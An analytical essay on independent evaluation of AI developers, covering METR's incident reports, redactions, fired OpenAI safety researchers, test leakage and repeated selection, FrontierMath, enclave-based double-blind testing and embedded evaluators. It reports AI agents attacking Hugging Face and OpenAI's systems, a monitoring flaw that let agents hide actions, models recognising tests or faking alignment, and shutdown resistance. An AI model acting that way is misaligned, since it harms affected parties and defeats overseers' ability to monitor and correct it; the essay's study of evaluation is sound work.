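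In a footnote, they say two other considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. METR needs strong working relationships with companies, and they were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They stand by their substantive claims, though.

The investigators had a public-spirited reason for restraint as well as a selfish one, because the public would know less if a harsh report led every developer to investigate its own accidents in private. But this restraint can affect a text in the same way as fear of losing a client, and readers cannot see which phrases it changed. Cotra was blunter that week on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and a major warning shot that might be the last. She stressed that these were her personal views.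 The contrast is weak evidence that OpenAI's comments toned anything down, because people usually write more freely on a blog than in an institutional report.

### Criticism that did not end the relationship

METR's experience with OpenAI after August suggests that developers don't reliably punish candour. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* credits METR's investigation with laying the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. Within days, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned about extinction. OpenAI still called its collaboration with METR an important precedent.

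In October METR and Redwood published more unwelcome findings, this time about OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. In November OpenAI named METR one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. UK AISI's critical reports on OpenAI's models are further evidence that an evaluator can publish bad news.

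OpenAI even benefited from the Hugging Face report. On November 16, California's attorney general sued the company over the attack. In a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman cited the "independent report" as part of the company's effort to be transparent. A report that had spared OpenAI would have been of little use as evidence of transparency.

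However, METR may have had unusual protection. In September OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised more access for outside evaluators, and dropping the best-known of them soon after a damaging report would have looked like retaliation. A small firm that few journalists had heard of could not count on the same protection. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also conceded that METR's new assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. There is no evidence that the August report was the reason.

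METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. Anthropic asked it to review a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an internal review and answers from Anthropic's staff, and asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions.

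METR looked at how much Anthropic had redacted and whether its stated reasons held up. It also asked whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the redacted material was relevant to METR's own disagreements. The redactions were relatively small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. They covered details such as how the company filters its training data. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

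METR did ask for more disclosure in one place. Anthropic had redacted its reasons for ruling out a dramatic jump in capability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and METR considered those reasons important to the argument. Anthropic then told readers that it had given METR an estimate of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4. It still withheld the estimate from readers, and METR thought that appropriate. Readers of this review know much more about what is missing than readers of the Frontier Risk Report do.

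METR also disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write down a simple misaligned thought, so a chain of thought with no sign of misalignment would be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. It warned that some of the resulting conclusions might be overconfident, though it agreed the risk was very low.

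An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine and three. The count seems to have fallen mainly because Anthropic improved its report after hearing the criticism, though METR also added a few new issues along the way. Reviews ought to work this way, but readers of the final text see a better argument from Anthropic and a milder review than METR first wrote. Outsiders can know that the number of issues halved only because METR disclosed the earlier count in a footnote.

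METR (2026) handled Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, better by publishing a review of each version it received. Anthropic sent the first version in February 2026 and a revised one in March. METR recommended that readers use the February review because it covered the original report. METR said several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak unless backed by further analysis. It worried that the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that they had missed. It also acknowledged that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

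In both cases METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion. METR may well have been right, since it judged Opus 4's abilities to be limited. But neither review shows what would happen if METR judged a model too dangerous and the developer disagreed.

### Why published criticism proves little about omissions

Outsiders can't tell from an evaluator's report what share of its criticisms it withheld. If one evaluator found ten serious problems and published all ten, while another found 40 and published ten, their reports would look equally critical. Publishing ten criticisms does show that an evaluator is willing to say something unwelcome. A report with few criticisms is no easier to interpret, because the model may have had few faults.

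To measure the share, someone would have to compare public reports with the private ones behind them. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report. The October findings on OpenAI's monitoring come from a 61-page report, and METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary of it. METR compared both versions of Anthropic's report and vouched for the redactions. No one has reported an independent reader doing the same for METR's own work.

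METR's statements that nothing else important is missing offer some reassurance, because a false one could ruin its reputation. But METR was judging omissions it had already agreed to. It judged them by how much they mattered to its conclusions, which depend on the questions it was free to ask. In the Hugging Face case, the agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems, but that was outside the scope, so leaving it out did not count as a redaction.

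### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who know where a developer's problems are. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained the data and helped them understand the agents' behaviour. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation. According to the Wall Street Journal, he had warned colleagues that METR might not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

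OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A month earlier, the news site The Information had claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The Wall Street Journal reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

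Korbak says OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put this in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He thinks the company implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He had also shared with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets.

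Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she once needed the access for work and had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove it. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It says a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in public. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the violations were not limited to work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company had not approved the use of Signal, but said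 this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not published the evidence, and says it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Employers often have legal and ethical reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal, and a company is entitled to investigate a leak of its model designs. Disappearing messages would make such an investigation harder, though Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The two accounts could also both be partly true. An employee could break a confidentiality rule during authorised conversations with an evaluator, and managers who disliked those conversations could enforce the rule more strictly than usual.

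The effect on other employees is the same whichever account is true. If they do not know what the three researchers did wrong, they cannot tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious choice is to answer an evaluator's questions briefly and volunteer nothing. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". So far this evidence comes from the dismissed researchers, who have an interest in the dispute, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it publicly.

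The three wrote to OpenAI's leadership, asking the company to keep its promises on outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, and argued that the promised openness would be credible only if the company gave something up to back it.

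Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that at the end of October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on new models until independent oversight existed. In November OpenAI named METR as an assessor, although Greenblatt had by then joined its staff. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off, but it did not. Their worry about staff is harder to reject, because in many of the new arrangements OpenAI can choose which employees the assessors speak to.

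In October, Anthropic gave its staff a clearer rule, telling them to share information with METR except in certain categories, including the design of its models. Employees can follow this rule without guessing, but the OpenAI leak also concerned model design, which can determine whether anyone can read a model's reasoning.

Evaluators can also ask a developer directly whether its employees have raised concerns. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had acted as a whistleblower over the risk report or the evidence behind it. If a developer answers no, the evaluator still has to find out whether employees would have felt safe coming forward.

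## Can tests be kept secret from the developer being tested?

Evaluators want a developer's staff to talk to them freely, but they have good reason not to tell those staff which questions they plan to put to the model. Suppose the group studying shutdown has written 20 scenarios in which an operator orders a model to stop. The results can predict how the model will behave elsewhere only if nobody has prepared it for those 20. If the developer learns what they are, it can prepare the model for them, and the score can rise without the model becoming more likely to stop in other situations.

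### How a test loses its value

The simplest way to spoil the test is to train the model on its scenarios. This can happen by accident, because developers collect far more training data than anyone could read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research as finding strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. It also cites a finding that leaked data inflates scores more in larger models.

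A developer can also train a model for a known kind of test without seeing any of the questions. If the developer knows that an outside evaluator interrupts coding tasks halfway to check whether the model stops, it can write thousands of similar tasks and reward the model for stopping. This training is legitimate, and it makes the model safer if the model also learns to stop in other situations. But the evaluator's test can't show whether it has, because the test covers only the kind of situation the developer trained for.

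Repeated selection requires even less knowledge, because the developer only has to see the scores. Suppose that every version of a model resists 10% of shutdown orders, and that a version passes if it obeys in all 20 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, a version passes with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A developer that submits ten versions, none better than the others, gets at least one pass with probability

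1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰,

which is about 73%. With 27 versions the figure is 97%. The version that passed would still resist one order in ten, and it would have only a 12% chance of passing 20 new scenarios. Trask and colleagues mention a real case in which a leading developer tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the best result. MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* identifies the developer as Meta.

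Hiding the questions doesn't stop a developer from having many versions of a model scored and reporting only the best result. To prevent that, the evaluator has to limit how many versions it scores for a developer or publish every score.

### How questions reach a developer

The developer receives most test questions when the test is run, because they arrive on its servers as readable text. A contract can forbid the developer to store the questions or train on them, and some developers offer a service that keeps no logs. But the evaluator cannot check that the developer follows these terms, and even an honest developer could break them by mistake.

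When a model's weights are public, an evaluator can keep its tests from the developer by running the model on someone else's servers. Epoch AI, a non-profit that writes benchmarks, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks, "for data security", according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Requests to Fireworks failed so often that Epoch scored a random sample of 100 problems instead of the full 290, which made the result less precise. Developers of closed models don't give evaluators this option.

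Test questions also reach developers when evaluators work with them. If a model resists shutdown, its developer will want the transcript, which contains the scenario. If a test fails for technical reasons, the developer's engineers will want to see the input that caused the failure. Such failures are common, and METR (2026) says it has become used to strange errors from working with unreleased models. Sometimes a developer can help without seeing any questions. For example, when Epoch ran into timeouts with Grok 4, it set a response-length limit that xAI, the model's developer, had recommended.

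Encryption cannot help with a transcript that the evaluator wants the developer to read. A contract is more useful, because the evaluator decides what to hand over and can limit who reads it and forbid its use in training. The evaluator can also send an invented case that shows the same fault instead of the transcript.

When evaluators give a developer feedback to help it fix a fault, they deliberately reveal the test. UK AISI reported on OpenAI's safeguards so that OpenAI would change the product, and some evaluators' findings now go directly into a developer's training work. Sharing a scenario this way may do a lot of good, but the evaluator then needs a new one to check the repair.

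A developer that pays for a test may gain the right to see it. An evaluator can prevent this only by rejecting such terms before it signs the contract. Epoch accepted them when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of original math problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve. The mathematicians who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements and had instructions not to discuss the problems by email. On December 20 OpenAI announced its model o3, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems, and a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned the company. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then drew wide attention to the connection.

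According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

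Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments under the LessWrong post. He wrote that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a condition of the deal. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one. It later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling all of them that an AI company was paying. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why its name stayed secret, but Epoch was responsible for not telling many contributors that any AI company was involved.

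Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several readers urged him to get this in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that a written promise would help much, because nobody could easily check it and people often don't notice what data they are training on. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from having the problems without breaking such a promise. It could score many small experimental models on them and keep the changes that worked, whereas a company without the problems would have to ask Epoch for each score.

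Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the held-out set, although Besiroglu's comment described it as already allowing independent checks. Glazer personally believed o3's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not yet vouch for it. Search Engine Journal quotes him promising that the coming test would be "airtight".

Epoch AI's results for o3 were lower than OpenAI's. Epoch lists several innocent explanations, including that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, given it more computing power, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290.

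Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. The best evidence comes from later models, for which Epoch AI has compared scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with scores on the held-out ones. The scores come from Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is a later, harder set of problems that OpenAI also commissioned.

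| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it has (the middle column). On Tier 4, all three models did worse on these problems, and after testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI wrote that it saw "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten percentage points better on them, but Epoch AI says the difference is not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from minus 5 to plus 25 points, so the data are consistent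 with either no unfair advantage or a sizeable one.

The comparison has other limits. It provides no direct evidence about o3. OpenAI has the text of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, so Epoch is withholding only some of the solutions to those. For Tier 4, Epoch also withheld the text of 20 problems, but it ran GPT-5.2 Pro on them by typing them into the ChatGPT website, which sent them to OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI had used the problems to guide its research towards better mathematical models in general, scores would have risen in both columns.

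Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to announce such ties itself. It now states on its benchmark pages that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept full control over publication.

### Testing a model that neither side will hand over

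Even under the best contract, Epoch would still have had to send its held-out problems to OpenAI's machines. The developer could instead give the evaluator a copy of the model, but the weights are among a developer's most valuable assets and could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in order to keep a test secret. So neither side will reveal its secret, whether that is the questions or the model. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation, criticises many earlier proposals because they protect only the developer. One would have required the developer to read and approve all of the evaluator's code.

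In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial of a method meant to protect both, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, the institute Brundage founded, tested the model on prompts about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content in Singapore. Both tests used PySyft, a program that OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes as the product of nearly a decade of work.

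The tests ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to look into. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory, so someone who removed the memory would find only scrambled data. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. An evaluator can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The evaluator can also rebuild the software from its public source code, or ask someone they trust to do so, and see whether the fingerprints match.

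Trask and colleagues illustrate the next step with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that compares two numbers, prints the answer and deletes everything. Each checks the program's fingerprint before sending in a balance. An AI test is harder because the programs also contain secrets. Google will not show outsiders all the code that runs Gemini, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores answers. The method therefore lets each side black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. Adding two arrays of numbers can be on the list because it cannot send data out of the enclave.

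In practice, the two sides proceed as follows:

1. They agree to run the test, and one of them rents the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to practise with.
4. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with the secret passages blacked out.
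5. A program confirms that the blacked-out passages use only approved operations. Each side reads the rest of the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side, or both, they had agreed on.

The tests ran successfully. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, and MINT Research reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report. AVERI took no payment, in line with its policy of refusing money from developers. The public learned that the method works on a small scale, but not how safely the model behaved, because neither side published a safety score. OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic had run an earlier trial in 2024, using only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

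Trask and colleagues cite an earlier NVIDIA article that puts the extra computing at under 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and reading code. They hope standard software will eventually do nearly all of this, so an evaluator could rely on it as people rely on the lock icon in a web browser.

### How much AVERI still had to trust Google

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together against them. In the trial, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model being tested. Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required more trust in Google.

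AVERI also could not check all the code. The team decided that rewriting Gemini's software to use only open, approved operations would take too much engineering, so some of Google's private code ran without inspection. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system either, because each build requires private signing keys. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation and the rest belong to Google's partners in the trial, so no outside security team has confirmed the result yet.

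The enclave protected AVERI against accidents much better than a no-logging promise would have. Under such a promise, the prompts still reach the developer's servers in readable form, and one careless setting could save them. In the enclave, they stay encrypted in memory and the key disappears at the end. But AVERI still relied largely on Google's good faith not to read the prompts deliberately. It would have relied on Google less if the enclave had run on another company's cloud and someone other than Google had verified the fingerprint.

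The method is also far from ready for the tests that matter most for the largest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many processors working together, with encrypted connections between them. A shutdown test in which an agent works for hours would need its whole simulated workplace inside the enclave. The enclave doesn't prove that the weights Google loaded are those of the product it sells. It also doesn't prevent a developer from training for a familiar kind of test or submitting new versions until one passes.

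On July 27, 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which tests models on data that their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them, while developers can submit models and see how they compare with competitors' models. Participation is voluntary. The first tests are for models that process images and text, and cover quantum science, genomics and video for public safety.

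NIST's test data are initially secret from developers, and the agency says it will keep them out of training. How long they stay secret depends on where the models run. If a model stays on its developer's servers, NIST has to send the questions there, and after the first run it relies on the developer's promise not to misuse them, as any other evaluator would. NIST also warns that good results on a few early datasets do not predict general performance. The first topics do not include a model's tendency to obey or resist.

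### Evaluators can leak too

Developers can reasonably object to trusting evaluators with unreleased models if the evaluators won't share their test questions. A leak by an evaluator could reveal a product before its launch or give outsiders a version without safeguards.

METR has rules to prevent leaks about unreleased models. It gives each model an animal codename, which staff use even in conversations where everyone knows the real name. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see what it writes, and they keep the code for that evaluation in a separate, secret copy. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a screen outside a room or a bet on a forecasting site. Even saying that METR does not have access to a certain model can help someone work out which ones it does have.

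METR tells staff in its confidentiality policy, "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info." They may make specific points that they can support from public sources, but should leave sweeping comparisons between companies to METR's official statements. This is a sensible way to protect developers from leaks, because an offhand remark from someone with inside access can reveal a lot. But it also limits public debate, because the people with the most inside knowledge are often less free than others to say which company worries them.

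METR had two security incidents in 2026 despite these precautions. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A fault in the app silently turned off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got the key to a developer's models by asking an agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing on public models. METR says it failed to notice partly because the developer had given it the credits for free, so there was no natural spending limit. METR was also accustomed to heavy use and odd errors from its own tests.

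In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but some output from restricted models had ended up in it. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers tried this entry point in passing and got no private data.

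METR called both incidents near-misses. It hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and arranged more outside security testing. It also showed its account to several of the companies it works with before publication, and made minor wording changes after their comments.

The incidents support the developers' refusal to hand over model weights. METR takes security more seriously than many small organisations could afford to, and it still put restricted output in the wrong database. But when developers keep their models on their own servers, evaluators have to send their test questions there, which exposes the questions to the developer. A well-designed enclave would reduce both risks, because neither side would have to store the other's secrets.

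### What secrecy costs

A secret test is harder to check. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Outsiders could do little to find the faults because Epoch had published only 12 of the 350 problems. But errors can go uncaught even in published problems. One contained a mistake that Epoch did not fix until January 2026, although several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

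Secrecy also makes it easier to dismiss a result. If the shutdown group reports that a model resisted in 10% of its scenarios but shows none of them, the developer can reply that the scenarios were unrealistic, and readers can't judge whether that's true. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's innovation department (ISED) published for an international network of government institutes, recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous material and for questions that could leak into training data. An evaluator that withholds questions can still explain how it wrote and checked them, and publish invented examples of the same type. ISED adds that withholding a few questions is not enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many more like them for training.

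Developers also need details to repair a fault. An engineer can learn very little from being told that a model resisted ten times in 100, but the transcripts that would explain the result also reveal the scenarios. Evaluators can address this by splitting the scenarios at random before any testing. Suppose an evaluator has 200 scenarios. It runs 100, the model resists in ten, and the evaluator gives the developer those ten transcripts. After the repair, the evaluator reruns those ten scenarios and runs the other 100. If the model now obeys in the original ten but resists in about ten of the new ones, it has learned little beyond the examples. If it also obeys in nearly all of the new ones, the repair has probably worked more widely.

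The group has to split the scenarios before it sees any results. If it kept only scenarios the model had already passed for the second half, a good score on them after the repair would be weak evidence that the repair worked. The group also has to write twice as many scenarios, and it can reuse the second half for a clean check only if the developer never sees it.

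## What do evaluators placed inside a company gain, and what does the company still control?

An embedded evaluator can study what a developer's models do during ordinary work. The group interested in shutdown could search the developer's records for times when an engineer told an agent to stop and the agent carried on, rather than relying only on scenarios it had invented. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the settings of the test. Records of ordinary work avoid part of that difficulty. But the evaluator has to work on the developer's premises and computers, and mostly under the developer's rules.

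### The September pledges and the October talks

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that outside evaluators should work inside AI laboratories. Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators employee-level access, and on September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. His promise was for "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

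Employees can usually read a company's internal messages, question any colleague and come across documents nobody thought to show them, but they have to keep what they learn secret. An evaluator with exactly the same rights could not report findings outside the company, so the value of the pledges depended on what evaluators were allowed to publish.

Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. CNA reports that they also worried that evaluators' staff might take proprietary information to rivals. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

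On October 14 METR proposed terms of its own. It asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. The next day Anthropic said what it thought outside evaluation of advanced models required. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the four conditions:

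- The evaluators have the expertise to judge a model's abilities and to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is pretending to be aligned.
- They are financially and operationally independent of the developer.
- They have enough access to learn how the developer trained its models and how its safeguards work.
- They are free to publish what they observe without prior restrictions.

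METR's requests are easier to check than Anthropic's conditions, since whether an interview is private is a yes-or-no question. Anthropic's list has the advantage of covering independence. As reported, neither list covers who chooses the evaluator. CNA notes that this worries experts because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and has promised to describe the scope of its work and the limits of its access.

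Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material. In the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, some details were removed without any note in the text. Under the new terms METR could write, for instance, that Anthropic removed both pages of evidence for METR's conclusion about a monitoring fault, and that one of them contained nothing sensitive.

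Readers still could not check who was right, but they would know where evidence was missing and that the people who had seen it objected to its removal. This should make Anthropic more careful about unnecessary redactions, if METR is willing to complain. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

METR does not get customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic has a duty to protect its customers' data, but customers are often the first to see a released model misbehave, so METR will probably depend on Anthropic's summaries for much of what happens outside the company. The exclusion of privileged information could matter most after a serious accident, because companies often have lawyers lead internal investigations, which can make the documents privileged. Incidents are one of the subjects METR is meant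 to assess. There is no sign that Anthropic has used privilege in this way. Without details of the architecture, METR may also find it harder to judge how far it can trust a model's written reasoning, though it could partly work around this by comparing what the model writes with what it then does.

If METR's staff used the company laptops to write new shutdown scenarios for a secret test, the scenarios would be on Anthropic's equipment before the test began. Writing them on METR's own machines and bringing them in only for the test would be safer.

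Anthropic says it cannot publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows a great deal to a few outsiders, who give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security companies. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs predicted that the six-person team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own evaluations, and that something would go unreviewed. He wanted Anthropic to add embedded staff as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was delighted with the arrangement and hoped other developers would copy it.

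Krell is surely right that six people cannot read everything. They can still have some effect on what they don't read, as long as they choose their own subjects and Anthropic cannot predict which records they will examine closely.

It is too early to judge the placement by its results. On October 20, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, and on November 5 it published a review of the section on automated research. In its list of publications, METR calls both external reviews, the same term it uses for reviews it wrote before the placement, and does not say whether the embedded staff contributed.

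### SecureBio and Faculty

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its outside evaluators:

- At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- At the top level, they have similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee. METR is the only evaluator there so far.

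SecureBio is at the lowest level. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

Anthropic has good reasons to extend trust gradually, especially in biology, where a careless publication could help someone build a weapon. A first review lets it see how well SecureBio protects secrets. But Anthropic will decide on the promotion after reading SecureBio's verdict on Anthropic's work, and until then it can also block publication. SecureBio therefore has more reason to be agreeable than METR, which is already at the top level. Anthropic could reduce this problem by announcing beforehand what earns a promotion, such as careful handling of secrets, and by stating that the findings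 won't affect the decision.

Anthropic announced in September that it was working on an arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, for model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. This looks more like ordinary consulting, in which the developer pays for the work. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, so it could lose more than a testing fee if Faculty embarrassed Anthropic. Faculty would struggle to meet Anthropic's own condition of financial independence.

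Faculty may still find real faults, because a developer that wants to fix its product has good reason to pay for honest tests. But a favourable public verdict from Faculty would deserve less weight than the same verdict from METR. Anthropic has also begun talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI tried out a short placement from July 21 to August 11, in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to CNA, but they had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI could redact their public summary, and they could not disclose those redactions on their own. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.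 They also said they had not verified OpenAI's claim to have patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards.

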